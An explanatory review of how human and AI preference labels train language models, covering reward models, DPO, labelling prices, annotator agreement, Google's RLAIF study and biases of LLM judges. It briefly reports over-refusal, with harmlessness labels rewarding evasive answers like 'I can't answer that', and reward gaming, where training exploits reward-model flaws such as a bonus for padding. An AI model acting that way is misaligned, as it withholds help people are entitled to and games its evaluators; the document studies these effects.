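# Human and AI labels for aligning language models: cost, quality and how much human labelling is needed

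## How labels train a model, what they cost and what counts as human-level

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in huge collections of writing. A model with only this training often gives unhelpful or false answers, so developers add a stage called alignment, in which they steer the model towards responses that people judge to be good. They do this with labels, which are recorded judgements that one response is better than another or that an answer meets some standard. In the early systems people gave these labels, but other language models now give many of them at a small fraction of the price. How well an AI label can replace a human one depends on what the label does in training and on whose judgement counts as correct.

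### From a preference pair to a trained model

Preference labels usually come in pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label showing which response the labeller judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. A person asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, so the pair doesn't show whether the person preferred the answer because it gave the correct name, because it was cautious or because it was longer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out that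 a model can learn from the better response even when both are wrong.

The best-known account of how developers turn such pairs into a better model is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They also ranked sets of four to nine responses, on some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields many labels, from 6 preference pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model.

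A reward model is a language model with a changed last layer: in place of a next word it puts out one number, the score of a response. Nobody knows the right number in advance, and the labels reveal only which response won. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a labeller picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) for each pair. A wrong label pulls the scores the wrong way, and this penalty makes the pull strongest on pairs that the reward model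 was already scoring confidently and correctly.

The formula also assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality. As Liu and colleagues note, real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and training a reward model without accounting for this can bias its scores. One remedy is to multiply the score difference by a reliability factor for each labeller. The formula then treats a labeller with a factor near zero as choosing almost at random, whatever the scores.

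Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model is also penalised for drifting away from the starting model, because otherwise it tends to find responses that score well through flaws in the reward model. No person labels anything at this stage. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons, then ran a million rounds of reinforcement learning, each with one summary for the reward model to score. The reward model applies what it learned from the human labels to many new responses, so errors in the labels spread to those responses too. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or RLAIF when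 AI labels replace human ones.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a shorter route without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. If the aim is a high score minus the penalty for drift, one can write down the ideal model exactly: it gives each response its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r shows that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. The loss for one pair is then

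−log σ( β · [ log(π(W) / π₀(W)) − log(π(L) / π₀(L)) ] )

W is the preferred response and L is the rejected one. π is a response's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. Training on this loss directly raises the probability of W relative to L. DPO is much simpler to run, though Liu and colleagues think an explicit reward model can do better when there are few labels or the formula's assumptions fail.

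Language models can replace people at nearly every step in this sequence. They can write the sample answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that text from stronger models has largely displaced human writing for this step, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, but that the picture is more mixed for preference labels. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to compare or grade responses, can also pick the winner of a pair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, the judges worked from the human annotators' guideline, without its remarks on using LLMs, and up to eight labelled examples. A judge can also score responses during reinforcement learning. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used one to grade each draft research report against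 a rubric, a written list of criteria, at a pace people could hardly match. Some labels need neither a person nor a language model, because a program can check a sum or count the lines of a poem.

### Who labels, and at what price

Crowd workers do short tasks through a platform, often with little training. Trained annotators have passed a test or work under supervision. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) hired people who had earned more than $50,000 on the freelance site Upwork, interviewed them, and kept those who got nine of ten trial items right. Experts give labels that require a qualification. Ten licensed physicians compared medical answers for *ProMedical* (2026), and ten physicians judged triage advice for *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). Legal experts checked consultations for *LexPilot* (2026) and the verdicts of LLM judges for *DLawBench* (2026), and 51 lawyers graded legal work for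 *JudgmentBench* (2026). *RAVEL* (2026) had 36 people with degrees, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, score pieces of writing.

Users also label model answers, mostly without thinking of it as labelling. Lambert describes users choosing the better of two chatbot answers shown side by side, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and voting between models on Arena, a public site. Developers don't pay an hourly wage for these labels, but they have little say over who provides them or how carefully.

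*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison of crowd-worker and LLM prices. Crowd workers and an LLM both labelled TikTok comments for hate speech, which is quicker than reading two long responses, so the paper's prices belong at the bottom of the range.

| Labeller | Task | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM (GPT-5.2, through OpenAI) | Classify one comment | $0.001 per label | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
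| Crowd workers (Prolific) | Classify one comment | $0.083 per label, at £9 an hour | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Trained annotators (Upwork) | Compare two analyses of a passage | $0.125 per item, about $10 an hour | *Beyond Fact Retrieval* |
| Writing experts | Score nine texts | $10 per set | *RAVEL* |
| Legal experts (Panshi Data, China) | Review legal consultations | $15 an hour | *LexPilot* |
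| Legal experts | Check LLM judges | $40–60 an hour | *DLawBench* |
| Lawyers (Snorkel AI) | Compare and score legal work | $125 an hour (estimated value) | *JudgmentBench* |
| Licensed physicians | Compare two answers against a rubric | $4 per pair, about 30 minutes | *ProMedical* |
| Physicians (Centaur Labs) | Judge triage advice | $200 an hour in the US, $125 elsewhere | *Sense and Sensitivity* |

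These figures are what research teams reported paying, or what they estimated the time was worth, not sellers' list prices. Expert costs vary widely. Half an hour of a physician's time cost $4 in one project and would have cost $100 at the American rate in another, so a claim that "expert labels cost too much" means little without the country and the supplier. *JudgmentBench* also used lawyers from two large firms who gave their time free, and valued partner-firm time at $1,000 an hour. Its total of $48,500 covered 1,530 pairwise choices and 1,539 rubric scores, or roughly $16 a judgement.

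An hourly rate can also mislead because buyers discard some of the labels they pay for. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared crowd workers with local students at working out whether "they" referred to one person or several. The crowd workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay all of them but kept only some of their work, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, against $68.75 for the students. Per 100 correct answers, the crowd workers were cheaper again, at $59.82 against $85.13. The paper gives no dollar figure for its LLMs, on the grounds that API prices poorly reflect the cost of running a model.

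For a developer buying at scale, the contract matters more than the price of a single label. Lambert estimates that a small vendor contract for preference data costs around $500,000, with the vendor delivering weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what the instructions mean.

### How often people agree

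Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, and real labellers do only moderately better. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of training pairs, and OpenAI's researchers, on a narrower set, agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from details that one reader noticed and another missed, although discussion also encourages people to conform. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not.

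Agreement has not changed much with better-qualified labellers and newer material. Lv and colleagues had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports, with three people judging each of 5,651 pairs. Any two labellers agreed 71.4% of the time, and agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The pairs were close calls because the researchers deliberately kept only the two best reports for each question.

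This kind of disagreement limits the score of any labeller, human or machine, because an experiment has to treat someone's labels as correct. These are the reference labels, and a labeller's preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which its choice matches them. Suppose that every pair has a better response and that each person picks it 83% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two such people would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of pairs. A labeller that always picked the better response would score only 83% against one person's labels, because those labels would be wrong on the other 17% of pairs.

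The InstructGPT reward model is an example of this limit. It predicted the choices of the labellers it was trained on 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other. But a model that matches this rate may still be able to improve. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% as a practical upper bound and conclude that their best model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. However, their test labels are majority votes of three experts, which are steadier than one expert's opinion. Under the simple assumptions above, a perfect labeller would match a three-person majority about 92% of the time. The real figure depends on how many of the pairs have a better response at all, but 71.4% is probably too low a ceiling, and the model may have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues' comparison implies.

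*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphics, calculates its accuracy ceilings from the raters' votes. Five raters judge each pair, and an average rater agrees with the majority 74.1% of the time. That figure is a little inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority; five people tossing coins would score 69%. An ideal predictor that is right whenever at least four raters agree, and guesses on every 3–2 split, would reach 76.7%, which means that nearly half the pairs split 3–2. The same method works for text, but these figures do not apply there because graphic design is more subjective than most of what people ask a chatbot.

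### Random and systematic error

Random error falls in no consistent direction, so more labels average it out. Even one person's judgements vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with so small a sample the true rate could be ten points higher or lower. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from independent slips, at the rate in the example above, the majority would have reached about 78%, so most of the error in that dataset seems to have been random. They still collected only one label for most pairs so that they could cover more pairs.

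Systematic error repeats in the same direction on similar items, so collecting more labels reinforces it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives an example using 30 pairs of texts, each with one side formatted in markdown (which produces headings, bold type and bullet points) and the other in plain prose. Two human readers chose the markdown side in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five LLM judges chose it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often on the same pairs. The sample is too small to establish the size of the gap for any one judge. But more labels from the same judge would carry the same bias, and a reward model trained on them would learn to favour markdown formatting.

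The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This is a fair starting point if "low" is read as relative, since human labels also show biases that Lambert lists, including a preference for flattery and long answers.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

Claims that AI labels have reached human level rest on at least three different measurements, and a method can pass one and fail another.

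The most literal test of human-level labelling compares AI labels with human labels. Researchers hold back some human labels, have the AI label the same pairs, and count the matches. The held-back labels should come from people whose choices played no part in training. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers from outside the training group, accuracy fell modestly, from 72.4% to 69.6%. Because the highest achievable score is well below 100%, an AI's score is meaningful only when compared with the rate at which people match the same reference labels.

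Developers usually care more about the finished model, so another test is to train one model on all the human labels and another on the cheaper substitute, then measure how often people prefer each model's responses. This gives a win rate. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity started from 500 human labels and spread them over a large unlabelled set. The full set, drawn from a public collection called HH-RLHF, had 50,000 original labels. With IPO, a training method related to DPO, the model trained on the spread labels beat the one trained on the original labels in 76.2% of 250 comparisons by four annotators. A tie would have been enough to count as human-level. The margin is so large that the original labels may have been rather noisy, which would make the standard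 easy to meet.

In a third usage, only the judge is called human-level, if it agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 preference pairs on legal questions, reports agreement of around 80% both between human annotators and between humans and its automatic labels. The check covered 5% of the pairs, fewer than 70, so a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. *HREF* (2024), which used ordinary educated readers instead of experts, reports agreement of 67.0% for people and 67.4% for the best GPT-4-based judge.

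This kind of parity is limited evidence of human-level quality, because an agreement rate doesn't show where the errors fall. In the earlier example, two people each choose correctly on 83% of pairs and agree with each other on 72%. A judge that is also right on 83% of pairs, but makes all its mistakes on one kind of question, would agree with each person on 72% as well. Pooling many people's labels would remove most of their mistakes, but the judge's mistakes would all remain even if its repeated labels were pooled.

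## Replacing every human preference label: Google's RLAIF experiment

The best early evidence that AI labels can replace all human preference labels comes from Google. Its researchers trained pairs of models that differed mainly in whether people or a language model had labelled the preference data, then asked human evaluators which model's responses they preferred. Anthropic had already automated more than half of the preference labels for one of its assistants, but people still supplied many of them.

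### What people still supplied in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to make a helpful assistant harmless without any human labels of harm. The assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it. They trained a new model on the rewrites and had it produce pairs of responses. For each pair, a separate language model picked the less harmful response according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle was to pick the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

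This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness still came from people, and Anthropic trained one reward model on both sets. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and 42,496 of the provocative prompts, while a language model wrote the other 140,335. Anthropic started from an assistant that had already learned to be helpful from human labels.

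Crowd workers found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. But the comparison was not a fair test of the two kinds of label. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". It then told the evaluators to prefer responses that explained their objections, so they marked down the older model for evasiveness that its training labels had probably encouraged. After too much training, the AI-labelled model sometimes reassured people who had asked hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

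### How Google produced its labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI preference labels directly, using no human preference labels to train the AI-labelled models. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took 92,000 human comparisons for summarisation from the OpenAI project by Stiennon and colleagues, and more than 40,000 for each dialogue task from Anthropic. They kept the prompts and responses but had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, relabel the pairs. They trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS.

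Each prompt gave the judge an instruction, the source text and the two responses, and ended with words such as "Preferred Summary=". Lee and colleagues recorded the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word. A label could therefore be 60–40 instead of a choice of one response, which preserves some of the judge's uncertainty.

Google's researchers tried up to 11 versions of the judge's prompt. The best one for summaries defined coherence, accuracy and coverage at length and asked the judge to reason in writing before choosing. The best prompt for helpfulness was a short instruction that also asked for written reasoning, and the best for harmlessness was a short instruction with two worked examples. But adding eight examples to the detailed summarisation prompt lowered the judge's agreement with human labels from 77.4% to 69.8%. Compared with the simplest prompts, the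 best ones raised agreement by only 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

The order of the responses also affected the labels. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position again on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. They therefore had it label every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities. If PaLM 2 L favours the first response equally strongly both times, the average is 50–50. The reward model then learns to score the two responses alike, whereas a single query would have taught it that one was better.

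With the best prompts, the AI labels matched the human ones on 78.0% of pairs for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compare the summarisation figure with the 73–77% agreement among people in the OpenAI data and conclude that the AI labeller does well. However, this comparison overstates how well it does relative to people, because their test kept only summary pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident, and such pairs are easier for people too.

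Lee and colleagues chose the prompts in the same test by checking them against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task, so the supposedly human-free process still used human labels. A team with no human labels for a new task couldn't choose a prompt this way, but these results suggest it would lose only a few points by using a simple one.

### Which model people preferred

For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on AI labels and another on the original human labels, then used each for reinforcement learning. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning. For summaries, this was PaLM 2 XS trained to imitate summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Evaluators ranked the responses from best to worst without ties, except in harmless dialogue, where they rated each response separately as harmless or harmful because many pairs were equally safe. Three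 people judged each of about 2,000 items across the whole study.

| Task and measure | As judged | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI-labelled model beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human-labelled model beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI-labelled beats human-labelled | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI-labelled model beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human-labelled model beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
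| Helpful dialogue: AI-labelled beats human-labelled | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: human-labelled model | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: AI-labelled model | 88% | 91% |

The right-hand column matters because reinforcement learning made the summaries longer, at 161 to 164 characters on average against 132 for the baseline, and people often prefer longer text. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve relating a response's relative length to its chance of winning, then used it to estimate that chance at equal lengths. For summaries, this correction removes more than half of the lead over the baseline. It removes about as much from the human-labelled model's lead as from the AI-labelled model's, so the two remain tied.

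A tie here means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. The tests used about 2,000 items in total, so they could have missed a gap of a few points. The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but set it aside when neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement once they adjusted for length. The result therefore covers only tasks where human labels helped.

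The AI-labelled model won on harmlessness by 12 points, a significant margin. But that score doesn't measure whether a response is useful. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered everything with "I don't know" would be perfectly harmless.

AI labelling was also much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's prices at the time, not PaLM's, and covers two queries per pair, each about 830 words or word-pieces long, plus a short written rationale. The human estimate uses Google Cloud's annotation rates for reading 304 words. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. The gap was wider in the 2026 comparison on hate speech, where the items were much shorter and human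 labels cost about eighty times as much as AI labels.

### Why labels that disagree with people can still work

Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels. The judge's random errors also do less harm than one might expect. Suppose one response leads another by two points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so that a careful labeller picks it 88% of the time. A careless labeller who reverses one verdict in five at random would pick it 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 73%, of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a lead of one point. With enough pairs, the reward model learns a smaller gap but still scores the better response higher.

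The judge's preferences probably also differed from the annotators' in consistent ways, because random error can't be the whole explanation. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels predicted unseen human choices 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. If the judge's errors had been mostly random, training on tens of thousands of its labels should have averaged many of them out and raised the second figure well above the judge's own 69.1%. Lee and colleagues point out that the human-trained reward model also had an advantage in this test, because its training and test labels came from the same source.

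Consistent differences between the AI and human labels do not necessarily make the finished model worse. The evaluators judged new responses and may not have shared all of the original annotators' preferences. The two sets of labels may also have agreed on the most useful changes, such as including details that the baseline's short summaries left out. A small model that has learned those changes may have little capacity left to reflect finer differences between the labels.

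Two further tests suggest that preference accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the finished model. In the first, Lee and colleagues replaced the large judge with one the size of the model in training, and agreement with human labels on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. The resulting model still beat the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge, and both figures were 59% after adjusting for length. The second test compared labels from a simple prompt, which matched human labels 76.1% of the time, with labels from a detailed prompt, which matched 78.0% of the time. People preferred the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length, even though its reward model was worse at predicting human choices (74.2% against 77.9%). Each finding rests on a single comparison, and Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from the second.

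The experiment therefore supports calling AI labels human-level only in the sense that people liked the finished model as much as one trained on human labels. It doesn't show that AI labels predict people's choices as well as human labels do, because the reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks. Models with equal win rates can still have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details in its summaries, such as an author's age, where the one trained on AI labels did not. The latter sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The researchers still regard labels from trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

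Google's researchers also trained on human and AI labels together, but this brought no improvement over human labels alone, with win rates against the baseline of 71% and 74% respectively. They did not try choosing which pairs people would label. The RLTHF experiment, described below, tests that approach on the same summarisation data.

### Whether the gain comes from a stronger judge

A large model was labelling data for a small one, so some of the improvement may have come from the large model's ability rather than from the use of preference labels. If so, the large model could instead write good answers for the small one to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this alternative in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, many open-source projects trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference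 labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues compared this procedure with training only on GPT-4's answers, using the same set of user prompts for both.

The preference-trained models imitated answers on 10% of the prompts and learned from AI labels, through DPO, on the remaining 90%. The imitation-only models used every prompt. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. When GPT-3.5 had written the answers to imitate, GPT-4's preference labels could raise the win rate by more than ten points. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well or better, whatever the base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

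Their explanation is that preference training can only reinforce good responses that appear in the pairs. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible responses, in which a weak model's typical response ranked around the 40th percentile and a strong model's around the 80th. Even with half a million pairs labelled by the true ranking, the weak model improved less by learning from comparisons of its own responses than by copying the strong model, because the pairs contained hardly any excellent responses. Preference training could work better than copying if the weak model sometimes produced responses above the 80th percentile.

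The base model also mattered. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preference pairs built from the responses of Llama 7B, a weaker model, and it reached a win rate of 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it reached on pairs built from its own responses. Llama 7B reached 45.0% on its own pairs and only 47.6% on Mistral's. This fits the idea that different sets of labels can produce similar results when the model being trained is the main constraint.

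This criticism has limits. GPT-4 was both labeller and evaluator, and no people judged the finished models. Using GPT-4 for both should have favoured the models that learned from its labels, but it may also have favoured models that copied its style. Sharma and colleagues also confine their claim to AI feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, so human preference labels can teach things that human-written answers don't. This difficulty doesn't apply to a language model, and having it compare two long answers may even cost more than having it write one.

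The criticism does not affect the tie between human and AI labels in Google's experiment, but it raises doubts about the size of the gain over the baseline. The baseline was trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries, and these were weak enough that evaluators preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI labels 79% of the time. A fairer baseline would have imitated summaries by PaLM 2 L, which supplied the AI labels, and the lead over it might have been much smaller.

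However, a stronger judge can't explain all of Google's results. The small judge still produced a clear gain, and so did direct-RLAIF, a variant without a reward model. In ordinary RLAIF, the reward model learns from responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model's responses, the reward model has to score writing unlike anything in its data. In direct-RLAIF, the judge itself rates every new response from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues multiply each possible score by the probability that the judge gives it and add up the results, so a judge evenly split between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. They then rescale this figure and use it as the reward.

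With the small judge, direct-RLAIF beat the summarisation baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. It also beat the model trained through a reward model with the same small judge in 60% of comparisons, or 56% adjusted. For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the model before training, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. That run used no stronger model, so preference training must have brought out something the model could already do but did not do reliably. The drawback of direct-RLAIF is that the judge has to run throughout reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary RLAIF needs it only once, to label the pairs.

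*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), from Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also reports useful labels when modest models, Llama 2 chat with 13 and 70 billion parameters, act as judges. The judge answers the question, criticises the two candidate responses using its own answer as a reference, and then chooses between them. Models trained on these labels improved on benchmarks, which is weaker evidence than human evaluators preferring their responses.

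### What developers now disclose

All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Today's judges are much better, but they also have to compare much better responses, so the old percentages may no longer apply. Few newer experiments seem to have asked people to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained with human or AI labels. Researchers still rely on the Google result. For example, *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), which proposes taking rewards directly from a language model's word probabilities, cites it as validation that AI feedback can substitute for human preference data.

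Anthropic has given the clearest recent statement of practice. It published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, and Azar (2026) covered the release in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The earlier constitution listed separate principles, while the new one explains at length how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses". In this part of the process, people supply the standard and a language model applies it, much as in 2022.

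Other disclosures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and "preference data used during reinforcement learning", but that entry doesn't separate human preferences from AI ones. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean human graders, LLM judges or automatic checks. Anthropic's account of its constitution confirms that AI rankings are used in current training, but doesn't give the number of human labels still used alongside them.

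## Errors that more labels do not remove, in AI judges and in people

Preference accuracy measures how often a labeller is wrong, but not whether its mistakes favour particular kinds of answer. This matters because reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the labels slightly over-reward something the language model can easily produce, such as length or flattery, training will produce more of it.

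### How a small bias grows in training

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula but adds half a point for every 100 extra words, and that in a typical pair one response is better by one point and the lengths differ by 40 words. An unbiased judge would pick the better response 73.1% of the time. The biased judge picks the better response 77% of the time when that response is longer and 69% when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, its accuracy is 72.9%, which is too close to 73.1% for any test of ordinary size to distinguish the two judges.

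Now suppose that 2% of the model's responses contain 400 words of padding, which makes them one point worse. The judge adds two points for the extra words, so it scores a padded response one point above a plain one, although people would choose the plain one 73% of the time. Only about 4% of pairs set a padded response against a plain one, so these mistakes lower the judge's overall accuracy by only about two points.

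A reward model trained on enough of these labels learns the same bonus for length. In the ideal trained model from the algebra behind DPO, with β at 0.25, a one-point lead makes a padded response e^(1/0.25), or about 55, times more likely relative to a plain one, so padding rises from 2% of responses to 53%. Halving β raises it to 98%. Real training stops short of this ideal but moves in the same direction. Ten times as many labels from this judge would only teach the reward model the bonus more precisely.

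The longer summaries in Google's experiment were a mild form of this growth, and they appeared with both human and AI labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) concludes that choosing a judge by its average agreement with people can hide its particular biases. Three of the four judges compared in the paper had a length bias, and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

### Position and length

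Some smaller open models are far more sensitive to the order of the responses than the PaLM 2 L judge in Google's experiment. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of responses to the same prompt in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order changed the judges' choice of winner on 55.4% of pairs, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

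A careless judge that picks its favourite with probability p each time, independently, contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 50%, so carelessness can't explain a higher rate. Gemma's rate is what we would expect from a judge that ignored the content and chose the first response 88% of the time.

*Judging the Judges* reports almost no position bias in five more capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. However, that test used pairs of identical responses, where calling a tie is easiest, so it could have missed bias that appears when the judge has to choose between two different responses.

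The usual remedy for position bias is to ask for a verdict in both orders and record a tie if the two conflict. This doubles the cost, and it turns some correct verdicts into ties along with those that depend only on position. In *Judging the Judges*, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% on 400 ordinary comparisons. On 200 pairs built so that the worse response had a superficial appeal, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 73.4% to 62.3%. Each of those pairs had a clear winner, so every tie counted as a mistake, although in training a tie does less harm than a wrong label.

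Length bias varies more from judge to judge. The same project had a model expand each of 50 answers to nearly three times its length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, the smaller scores could easily be due to chance. All five judges usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete, choosing it over a cut-off version in at least 88% of 25 pairs.

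None of the prompting methods reduced length bias in every judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown formatting from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The method that most improved agreement with people combined this reasoning with a rubric and showed the judge the answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's markdown bias was then 0.73, no lower than the original 0.68. A developer who chose a method by agreement alone would therefore have kept the markdown bias.

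### A judge's own answers and those of its relatives

It is hard to tell whether LLM judges favour their own answers, as many researchers have reported, or are just judging quality, well or badly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores that ten recent judges gave their own output and other models'. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. A strong model's output may deserve a higher score, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for confounding differences.

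A judge that answered a hard question wrongly is also likely to be bad at grading answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer through ignorance rather than self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to prefer that answer. They then replaced it with another model's failed answer to the same question, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

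Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded this control. The remaining bias was uneven. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries. Written reasoning reduced self-preference in some judges but seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

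*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gives evidence that self-preference can still matter in a specialist field. Eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model favoured its own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest, and neither answer quality nor presentation order explained the effect. Self-preference seems to be smaller than early tests suggested, but a developer can't assume that a particular judge is free of it.

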